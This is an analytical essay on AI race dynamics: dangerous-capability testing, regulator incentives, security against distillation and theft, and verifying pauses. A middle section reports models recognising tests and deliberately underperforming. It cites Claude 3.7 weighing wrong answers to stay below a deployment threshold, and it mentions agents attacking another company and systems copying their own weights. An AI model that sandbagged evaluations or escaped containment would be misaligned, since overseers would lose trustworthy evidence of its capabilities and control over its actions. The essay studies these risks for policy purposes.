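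Tests also raise false alarms. If 10 percent of safe systems trigger one, then out of 100 systems, 20 of them dangerous, the test halts 16 dangerous ones and 8 safe ones, so a third of the halted systems are safe. If only one system in twenty were dangerous, about 70 percent of the halted systems would be safe, and a developer in a hurry could easily assume that its own alarm was false. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, list this as a barrier to effective testing, warning that people under a tight deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

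A developer can act on an alarm without cancelling the system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could eventually decide whether a risky model may be released. After a bad result, they could require more tests, more safeguards around the model or further training on different data. The example assumes that such fixes always work. If a quarter of them failed and the developer released those systems anyway, the risk would be 4 percent instead of 2. Testing is therefore more useful when safety research has produced fixes that work.

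### Testing when a rival is close

Few race models can represent a developer that runs a good test and ignores the result. Tan assumes that time spent testing makes the system safer, and Gan counts testing as part of safety research. Choi and colleagues' release model separates the test from the release, but its firms always act on what they learn.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies information separately, though with one company and a regulator instead of a race. The company learns about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, so a company that holds back keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives.

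In a hypothetical example, a larger system is worth 1 to its developer if it is safe and −3 if it is dangerous, which has a 20 percent chance. Scaling up now is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If a delay reduces payoffs by 5 percent but reveals whether the system is dangerous, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, because the developer can scale up only if the system is safe. A delay that reveals nothing is worth only 0.19. The delay is worthwhile here only with evaluation, so restraint and evaluation are also complements.

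In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator caps how far a company may scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives the best worst-case guarantee, even if the company knows more than the regulator. The company is more eager to scale up than society would like, so if it stays below the cap, it has a reason for caution that also benefits society.

A rival makes waiting less attractive. In the invented case, the developer would stop waiting if it thought there was more than about a 74 percent chance that a rival would take the whole market in the meantime. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models this pressure, though not for AI. Two players can each pay to learn whether a risky action is a good idea, and each fears that the other will act first. Learning for longer therefore also means risking being beaten. Players who start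 out fairly optimistic gather less information than they would alone and more often take the risky action immediately.

Competition can also change what a developer does once it has the result. In the first example, two-thirds of alarms are genuine, and releasing a system after an alarm carries a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. Two developers are level, the prize is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If one developer gets an alarm and releases anyway, it has a two-in-three chance of avoiding catastrophe and then an even chance of the prize, so releasing is worth 0.33. If pausing alone would cut its chance of winning to 20 percent, pausing is worth 0.2, so it releases.

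If its rival would also pause, however, pausing keeps the developer's chances even and is worth 0.5. The rival, whose system is safe, also gains when both pause. If it refuses, the developer releases its own system, which may ruin them both, and the rival gets 0.33 instead of 0.5.

Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme of this kind, called coordinated pausing, in 2023. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. Bova and colleagues recommend considering the scheme when tests have repeatedly underestimated the danger and stronger systems are about to arrive.

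The scheme has two weaknesses in the example. Once the first developer has paused, the rival could win 80 percent of the time by carrying on, so the first developer needs some assurance that the rival will pause too. False alarms also become more disruptive, because any alarm stops every developer. If three developers each test a system with a 24 percent chance of triggering an alarm, there is a 56 percent chance that everyone stops.

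### How late a test detects danger

In the models described so far, a test either catches a dangerous system or misses it. In practice, danger grows as systems improve, and developers may notice only after a system has passed the danger level where they meant to stop. In a 2024 model, Bova and colleagues measure this delay. They place danger on a single scale and assume evaluators have tests for different points on it. A system's estimated danger is the highest level that any test detects, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

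The density and quality of the tests at each level determine their sensitivity, *k*. If *k* is constant, the chance that the tests have failed to notice a system that is a distance *d* above the danger threshold is

e^(−*k* × *d*).

This works like a hazard rate, except that the chance of detection builds up with danger instead of time. On a long enough scale, the estimate is too low by 1/*k* on average.

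Bova and colleagues compare strong and weak testing on a danger scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 5. A sensitivity of 2 for strong testing and 0.5 for weak testing reproduces their results. With strong testing, evaluators notice that a system has crossed the threshold when danger is on average 0.5 units above it. With weak testing, they notice at about 1.5 units above, and there is a chance of just under 10 percent that they never notice.

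If both kinds of testing become very weak above a danger of 6, perhaps because nobody funded harder tests, the chance of never noticing is about 10 percent with strong testing and 40 percent with weak testing. If the threshold is above the level where testing drops off, the chance exceeds 80 percent for both. A limit on dangerous capabilities is therefore of little use unless the tests extend well beyond it.

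Slowing down does not by itself reduce this overshoot. If danger rises by one unit a year, strong testing detects the crossing about six months after it happens. If development goes half as fast, detection takes about a year, and the system is just as dangerous by then. The slower developer has unknowingly spent twice as long above the threshold, which increases state hazard. Slowing down helps if evaluators use the extra time to build better tests.

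If outside assessors estimate the danger at half its true level, a laboratory can comply with Gan's ceiling on monthly hazard while running twice the intended risk. In Gan's scenario, halving the hazard takes 2.9 months of safety research with all of the laboratory's computing power, and the laboratory could skip that work because of the assessors' mistake.

To represent competition, Bova and colleagues simulate companies that invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back as commercial pressure grows. The early investment keeps the estimates accurate, and the danger seems well understood for years. Then systems outgrow the tests, and the error in the estimates rises suddenly just past the threshold. The simulation assumes the cutback rather than deriving it from companies' choices.

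Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to divide their budget between testing for the dangers that seem likely next and testing for the threshold. Errors accumulate if evaluators test only for the likely next dangers, because each forecast builds on an earlier underestimate, but if they test only for the threshold, they may not notice that systems are approaching it. The model does not include false alarms, and Bova and colleagues say they could not work out the sensitivity of any actual set of tests.

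### Paying for vigilance

Evaluators also need an incentive to find unsafe systems. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to the SAFE and UNSAFE race of Han and colleagues. Governments license the regulators, and every AI company must hire one. In the paper's main example, a regulator that invests in good methods catches 60 percent of unsafe companies, and one that doesn't invest catches none. An unsafe company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one, which leaves it a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival.

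Good evaluators can be enough to make companies choose safety. With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 60 percent risk of a setback, skipping safety against a safe rival is worth 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 of the prize per unit of time, more than the 0.5 from staying safe. Good evaluators reduce the value of skipping safety to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.44, so staying safe is better. If the detection rate were much higher, companies would also choose safety in cases where society would prefer them to take the risk and go faster.

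The difficulty is getting regulators to invest in good methods. Suppose these methods cost a regulator 1, the government pays it 1.2, and companies behave safely only when they can see their regulator is vigilant. The regulator's profit then depends on how the government pays it.

| Payment | Regulator invests | Regulator does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee for every regulator | 0.2 | 1.2 |
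| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Fee that the government takes back after a missed case | 0.2 | 0 |

Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator only for catching unsafe companies, which looks efficient. But companies behave safely when a regulator is vigilant, so the regulator catches no one and loses its investment. Regulators then stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe. The last payment scheme, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, rewards the regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour.

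The payment works only if the government discovers the cases that a regulator missed, which the model assumes it always does. If the government discovers only some of them, the payment must exceed the cost of good methods divided by the share it discovers. At a payment of 1.2, it must discover more than 83 percent. If it discovers half, it must pay more than 2.

Harsher penalties for developers may not solve the problem either. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" in inspection games, in which an auditor and the party it audits choose at the same time. Suppose an audit costs the auditor 1 and finding a violation is worth 10. The auditor is indifferent about auditing when a tenth of developers break the rules. If a developer gains 2 by breaking them and the fine is 4, developers are indifferent when the auditor checks half of them. Doubling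 the fine halves the auditing rate to a quarter, and a tenth of developers still break the rules. In laboratory experiments, people inspected less when penalties were higher, but potential offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts.

Evaluators whose income comes from the developers they test have a further reason to be lenient. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares them to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. It also cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before the release of Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants differed only by luck, the best score would be about two standard deviations above the average. A developer that wanted to look safe could likewise run many tests and report only the least alarming result.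 The effect of this dependence on the market is less clear. In the simulations, market concentration rose slightly when the participants followed fixed rules and fell when language models made the decisions.

### Tests that miss abilities

When a system fails a test for a dangerous ability, it may lack that ability, or the evaluator may not have known how to draw it out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of measuring dangerous capabilities as still at an early stage, and notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use. One of its research priorities is to find better ways of drawing out harmful abilities.

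More tests help only if they are informative. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, consider a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times. Before testing, there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned, in which case it would insert a security flaw into 1 percent of its work. A misaligned assistant would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, so a clean record lowers the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

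That calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a misaligned assistant recognised every test and behaved well in all of them, it would have a clean record just as an aligned one would, and the chance of misalignment would still be 50 percent. If it recognised 90 percent of the tests, only 100 would be informative. It would pass all of those 37 percent of the time, so a clean record would lower the chance of misalignment only to about 27 percent.

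### Models that recognise tests

Some models have already recognised tests. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, in a test whose documentation said that strong biology results would prevent the model's deployment. Claude planned to give some wrong answers to stay below a 50 percent threshold, then reasoned that this was probably a test of ethics and gave the correct answers. It behaved well because it recognised a test, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests in its 2024 study of leading models.

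Researchers call deliberate underperformance on an evaluation sandbagging. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) points out that sandbagging could keep a model below the capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Warning signs include correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and lower scores on benchmarks than on comparable real tasks. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) models a system that faces a series of tests and may be withdrawn if it appears too dangerous. It proposes a statistical test that uses only the sequence of scores to tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability.

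A system has more reason to sandbag, or hide an ability, if developers act on every alarm. In the first example, suppose that heeding every alarm led systems to hide so well that the test caught only 50 percent of the dangerous ones. The risk would be 5 percent, slightly below the 6 percent that comes from catching 80 percent and ignoring half of the alarms. Heeding every alarm would carry more risk if the test caught fewer than 40 percent.

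### Short testing windows

Evaluators may also run out of time. Bova and colleagues' 2024 paper reports that leading companies typically gave outside evaluators limited time with new systems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release with far fewer resources than its own example protocol recommends. Releasing first attracts users, so a rival's expected release date can act as a deadline.

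If a test finds dangerous systems at a steady rate and catches 80 percent of them in eight weeks, it catches about 33 percent in two weeks. In the first example, cutting the test to two weeks raises the risk from 2 to 6.7 percent, even if the developer heeds every alarm. This is slightly worse than running the full test and ignoring half of the alarms.

A developer could relieve some of this pressure by starting evaluations earlier. The proposal for release regulation recommends running them during training as well as afterwards, which would also reveal dangers before the company began using the finished system internally. Evaluators embedded in a company, which Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept in September 2026, could run these evaluations without waiting for a release date.

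## Security, leaks and how long a lead lasts

A developer that acts on an alarm loses time, and how much this weakens its position depends on how quickly its rivals catch up. Security can slow a follower that learns from the leader, so the leader can pause for longer before losing its lead.

### How a follower closes the gap

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to his takeoff model. It starts six months behind the leader, and its progress each month has two parts:

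progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more computing power and better models. The follower also progresses through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6 percent in Gan's scenario, and stops if the follower catches up.

Diffusion initially supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, diffusion weakens as the gap narrows, until the follower relies almost entirely on its own research. In Gan's simplified version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, this doubles the time needed to catch up. Suppose the follower begins by covering one month's worth of the leader's progress each month. It closes about 4.1 months of the six-month gap in the first half-year and the remaining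 1.9 in the second, so it catches up after 12 months instead of the six it would need at its starting speed.

A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down in this way. The first four followers in the next table start at the same speed, but each depends less on diffusion than the one before. Each follower's own research is measured relative to the leader's full-speed research at the same capability and date.

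| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Own research, relative to the leader's | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

The last follower has as much computing power as the leader and gets nothing from diffusion. It needs only 4.4 months to cover ground that took the leader six, because the leader had half as many chips when it started that stretch. Diffusion would shorten the time further.

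Gan assumed a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, then calculated the 81 percent as the diffusion share that would make both true. In the simplified version, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94 percent if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. The scenario also implies that the follower's own research produces only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would. If that figure is too low, the follower would catch up with a halted leader in less than a year.

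A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, since diffusion cannot carry the follower past it. In Gan's scenario this takes only 0.86 percent of the leader's computing power, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If three laboratories with no foreign rival chose together, they would use 0.06 percent, and at that level the follower overtakes after about 13.6 months. If the follower's own research ran at 0.42 of the leader's pace, as in the third row, the same formula would require about 9 percent. A leader can therefore slow down most without losing its lead when the follower mostly copies, and security can also slow that kind of follower most.

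### What a longer lead is worth

To estimate the effect of better security, Gan halves the diffusion rate. The catch-up time rises from 12 to only 14.9 months, rather than doubling, because the follower also does its own research, which accelerates as its computing power grows. The leader can pause for 15.2 months without losing its lead, and the worldwide probability of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent. About 4 points of that drop would occur even if the leader paused for only 12 months. The other 7 come from the longer pause, so security and restraint are complements in this scenario.

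Restricting the follower's chips also lengthens the lead. Halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter adds 1.5. These cuts differ in size, so the figures can't be used to rank the policies. For small changes in the simplified version of the model, cutting either diffusion or the follower's own research by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months.

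### Rules that make one country safer and the world less safe

A foreign follower also changes which pacing rules work. In Gan's scenario, capping monthly hazard lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and limiting laboratories to older models for AI research lowers it to 68 percent. With a follower racing behind, the cap raises the worldwide probability from 80 to 97 percent, and the older-models rule raises it to 87 percent.

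| Policy in the leading country | Worldwide risk | From the leader's systems | From the follower's systems | Worldwide risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
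| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

Both harmful rules slow the leader mainly at the end of the takeoff period, when systems are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous levels, and Gan assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay over the whole period, so less of it falls at the end.

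The increase in risk depends on an assumption about how the race ends. In the first three columns of figures, the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening against it. In the last column, both countries carry on until they finish. In that case, the ceiling and the older-models rule leave the risk at 97 to 99 percent, about the same as in a full-speed race. Fixed shares of 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety still lower it to 86 percent.

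The AI Futures Project, whose proposals Gan tests, ranks them differently. Its *How to pace the US frontier* presents a limit on each company's risk as the ideal rule, because such a limit saves most of the delay for the late stages, when time is most valuable and stronger models can help with alignment. But the group accepts that if laboratories are poorly protected against theft and copying, it may be better to spend the extra time at lower capability levels, where competitors have less to take. Gan and the group differ mainly over how closely a follower can track the leader.

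### How much followers copy

Gan takes the figures for both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. In the group's judgment, China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms.

The best-documented channel is distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. By October it was accusing seven. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed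 more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The campaign made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and Alibaba used the records to train its own Qwen models.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make a similar accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and say that it shortens development considerably. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from research into industry. According to the article, though, distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power.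 Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique.

This evidence shows that copying is widespread, but it does not show how much of the followers' progress depends on it. The number of exchanges measures how hard a laboratory tried to copy a model, not how much its own model improved. Anthropic is also an interested party, because it sells the model that others are copying and has argued publicly that the United States should not make it easier for China to catch up.

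Better defences could test Gan's scenario. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that new measures have cut distillation of its models by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation accounted for all of the diffusion in Gan's scenario and every leading laboratory cut it by 90 percent, the follower would initially progress at about 27 percent of its former speed. If Chinese laboratories kept pace after such a cut, either their own research would have to be stronger than Gan assumes or they would have to be learning from the leaders in other ways.

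Defences have been uneven so far, which makes the results of any such test less clear. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes reports that two Chinese laboratories turned to OpenAI's flagship model after Anthropic tightened its protections. The reports rely largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical evidence for them. If they are accurate, the strength of diffusion depends on the least protected leading laboratory, and one company's security does little to protect its country's lead.

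Copying may also transfer abilities without the precautions that went with them. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic says that the Chinese company Zhipu distilled cybersecurity skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. A US government centre later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable at cyber operations of the models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. Anthropic found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get around. This fits Gan's assumption that the follower is less safe than the leader at the same capability, but one case reported by a competitor is weak evidence for it.

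### Losing the lead all at once

Gan's equation describes a steady leak, but a thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once, and a lead that should have lasted a year disappears. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that skilled state attackers may be able to steal such data despite strict precautions, and points out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

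Suppose a leader's model has a 5 percent chance of being stolen each month. A leader that pauses for 12 months then has a 54 percent chance of avoiding theft throughout. Halving the monthly chance raises this to 74 percent. These numbers are invented. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that real ones are hard to give because AI may help developers build defences that reliably stop attacks, but it may help attackers more, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

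Contrary to the usual argument for racing, the AI Futures Project concludes that a company could have a larger lead when it reaches superhuman AI if it slows down while rapidly improving its security. It judges American companies to be far from secure against a determined state, so if one races to superhuman AI, China may steal the model almost immediately. If security does not improve during the delay, the company gives up time and still loses the model.

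### Security as something a developer buys

Anthropic says that such measures meant turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens (the units of text that models process) of paid traffic. Some developers had to update their software, and the filters may block some legitimate requests, though fewer than one in a thousand. These measures mostly affect sales and customers, not the speed of research. Protecting weights from spies, by contrast, can restrict the work of a laboratory's own researchers.

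Very few race models include security as a choice with its own cost, and none of those described so far do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats safety, security and impact evaluation as one investment that companies cut to go faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss theft at length, but the countries in their payoff table can only race or not race. Gan changes the diffusion rate by hand, without modelling what the change would cost or whether it is feasible.

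Existing models of security spending leave out the race. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender pays for testing and repair, and an attacker sees this and decides how hard to search for weaknesses. The attacker may give up on a weakness that the defender is likely to find first, so visible spending can deter attacks. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes an opposing effect, in which an attacker's AI wears down the defences, so a defender that invests more also gives the attacker more to gain from investing. A race model that includes security would need to account for which effect is stronger, because that determines how much longer a lead lasts for each dollar spent.

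A race model that includes security would also need to keep it separate from the containment of a developer's own AI systems. Both use access controls and monitoring, but containment lowers the hazard directly, whereas security mainly gives the developer more time. A laboratory could be well protected against spies and still lose control of its own agents, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Security and containment overlap if a system copies its own weights to an outside computer, where a rival might find them.

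### Publishing everything

Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory in a country published its capability findings at once. All of them would then work from the same frontier, so speed would no longer improve a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize. A laboratory that arrived a month earlier would bring all the others forward too, so it would face added danger from the whole industry's systems, not just its own.

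These two changes remove the incentive to race. In Gan's scenario with three laboratories, they cut capability research from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent, the same as under a common rule. Removing only the contest for the prize cuts it to 0.33 percent.

Gan presents this as a benchmark because real publication would fall short of it. Laboratories could keep some research private. They could also publish late and have a head start for as long as the delay lasted. Under his formula, a laboratory three months ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 38 or 39 percent chance of winning the prize instead of 33 percent, so late publication would restore some of the reward for speed.

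Foreign rivals could also read the published findings, which Gan's calculation leaves out. In his two-country model, this would raise the diffusion rate. Doubling that rate in the simplified version would cut the time a halted leader has from 12 months to about eight. Publication could therefore calm a race among American companies while making it harder for the United States to pause alone. Sharing the findings only with domestic laboratories would require enough security to keep them from everyone else.

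The case for secrecy is much weaker for safety findings. In Gan's scenario, if both countries carry on until they finish, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94 percent probability of catastrophe. The probability falls to 47 percent if the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. In the extended Armstrong race, by contrast, both developers were better off when the leader kept its safety research private, but in that model only the winner could cause a disaster.

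Safety findings are hard to separate from capability findings, since much research improves both. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the research they do with computing power reserved for safety. A company that used this computing power for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code and algorithms out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their strongest systems. The group would start by reserving about 5 percent of computing power and let auditors approve exceptions.

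Secrecy also hides restraint, which is why Fudenberg and Koh found pacing harder to sustain when progress is hidden. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a similar problem for a national project to build superintelligence. If spying works, adversaries may keep pace with the project. If it fails, they may fear progress they cannot see and respond with military force. Better security can therefore give a leader more time to pause while making it harder for others to tell that it has paused.

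## What rivals can see, and which agreements can hold

A developer that pauses where nobody can see it gives its rivals no reason to pause too. Similarly, each party to an agreement to pause must be able to check that the others are keeping their promises, and must find out about cheating early enough to respond. How hard this is depends on whether a promise concerns slowing down or safety research.

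### What an inspector would have to observe

The table compares what an inspector would have to observe under each of Gan's six pacing rules. The last column gives the simplest way for a developer to cheat on each rule.

| Rule | What an inspector must observe | Simplest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, all computing power to customers | That no computing power trains or improves models | Hide research among customer traffic |
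| Pause with safety research | That capability research has stopped, and that the safety share does safety research | Label capability research as safety research |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety, or for safety alone | How the laboratory classifies its computing power, and what safety research it publishes | Label capability research as safety research |
| Only older models for AI research | Which model the researchers use | Use the newest model without recording it |
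| Ceiling on monthly hazard | The hazard, as outside assessors estimate it | Withhold evidence that a system is dangerous |

A halt in training is the easiest of these to check, because training a large model keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. But AI models also do part of the work of AI research, and a model that writes research code uses chips in much the same way as one that answers a customer's question. An inspector who can tell training from inference (the use of a finished model) would still have to find out whether the model was working for researchers or customers.

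A small amount of hidden computing power also preserves a disproportionate share of a laboratory's speed, because speed in Gan's model grows with the square root of computing power. A laboratory that claims to have paused, but keeps 1 percent of its chips on capability research instead of the usual 50 percent, would still advance at 14 percent of full speed.

Safety research is harder to check than a halt because it looks like capability research from the outside. Both use the same chips and often the same people, and much of the work serves both purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came partly from alignment researchers, and it also helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Testing for a dangerous ability means drawing it out as fully as possible, as a company would if it wanted to sell that ability.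 An inspector would have to judge what the researchers intended and what they will do with the results, which can't be learned by inspecting the hardware.

The pause that gives the most protection is therefore one of the hardest to verify. In the earlier comparison of twelve-month pauses, the probability of catastrophe was 15 percent when all capability computing power moved to safety research and 57 percent when it all went to customers. In the first pause, safety research has a 55 percent share of computing power. If a tenth of that share were really capability research, the laboratory would advance at a third of full speed.

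Evaluation is easier for outsiders to check because they can run the tests themselves. Security is harder to check. Inspectors can examine access records and locked rooms, but a theft may leave no trace, and a laboratory that shows its defences to a rival's inspectors also shows them where the defences are weak.

### Rewarding what inspectors can measure

A regulator might respond by rewarding or requiring only what it can see. This can go wrong, as the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991. In their model, an employer pays a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the same time and energy, a bonus for a measured task leads the worker to do more of it and less of the others. For example, a school that pays teachers for test scores may get less of the teaching that the tests don't cover. Holmström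 and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, even when the employer measures the rewarded task perfectly.

In an invented example, a developer chooses how many months to delay and how many units of safety research to do, and a regulator can count only the months. The developer has its own reasons to do both. An extra month of delay or unit of research is worth 6 to it at the start, and this value falls by 1 with each one of that kind it adds. Because both draw on the same staff and money, an extra one of either costs an amount equal to the number of months and research units so far, added together. Without a reward, the developer chooses 2 months and 2 units of research, where another of either would be worth 4 and cost 4.

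If the regulator pays 3 for each month of delay, the developer delays for 4 months but does only 1 unit of research. At that point, another month (including the reward) and another unit of research are each worth 5 and would each cost 5, so the developer gains nothing by adding either. In the simple formula from earlier, a system's safety depends on waiting time multiplied by the rate of research, so the last column of the table measures the protection.

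| Reward per month of delay | Months of delay | Units of research | Delay × research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A small reward helps a little. A reward of 3 doubles the delay but achieves nothing, and a reward of 6 produces a long delay with no safety research.

The result reverses if delaying makes safety research easier. A company that halts capability research has idle chips and researchers, and if it moves them to safety, rewarding the visible delay also increases the hidden safety research. This is more likely when the company keeps its income during the pause. If it loses customers and investors, it has less money for safety research. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A government could follow this advice by regulating companies' speed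 and paying universities for safety research, although companies might then cut their own.

### Knowing how close a rival is

Knowing more about rivals does not always make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases in their race model: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. The earlier calculations all assumed the third case.

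Suppose nobody knows anything. All *n* teams choose the same safety *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the maximum capability. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it, where *e* is the enmity. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its system is now less safe by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

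*s* = μ/(*en*),

and no team cuts its safety further. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.4, safety is 0.4. The table gives the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for this case and for one where skill matters much more and the teams are as hostile as the model allows.

| What two teams know | μ = 0.4, enmity 0.5 | μ = 2, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 0% |
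| Their own capability | 82% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 73% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns, because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell when cutting corners would be worth the risk. Which of the other two cases is safer depends on the column. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak, which rarely happens when μ is large. When teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often. But when μ and enmity are both low, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader that sees a clear gap can take some precautions and still stay ahead.

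In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the better-placed team always wins, however small its advantage. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), adds luck. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a lead raises a team's chance of winning. A team whose score is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 77 percent at 6 and 98 percent at 20.

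Revealing capabilities then makes teams that are far apart compete less and teams that are close cut more corners. In their simulation with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning so little that most teams who know both capabilities stop making it, while teams that know only their own still worry about being behind. A race in which teams know neither capability remains at least as safe as one with open or private knowledge. At these values the harm from openness also has an upper limit, because Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a disaster risk of about 49 percent with or without knowledge of the rival.

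It is unclear how decisive the race to advanced AI would be. Emery and colleagues suggest it would be decisive if progress comes from running known algorithms on more chips, because everyone could then work out who is ahead. If success instead depends on finding an unknown algorithm, luck matters more and openness is safer.

They also let the losers' systems cause disasters. Losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners on safety, and every team has a reason to rely on the others' precautions. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and enmity is 0.5, each team is a quarter less safe under their formula if the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's than if only the winner's counts.

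### Seeing a rival speed up

In both of these models, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use what it knows only to decide how much safety to give up. Developers in a long race can also respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh study this by adding a lag to their pacing model. A firm deploys a new capability a fixed time after developing it, and the capability earns profits, creates danger and becomes known to the firm's rival only at deployment.

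Suppose both firms have promised to pace, and one secretly races. Its rival notices only when the first of the faster models appears. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the cheater's lead, because neither firm can go faster than full speed. If safety advances at half that speed, the lead is half the time the rival took to notice.

Whether the lead is worth having depends on the danger. For the earlier values (α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and a safety speed of 0.5) and a hazard that is constant above the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the longest lag at which pacing can last.

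| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
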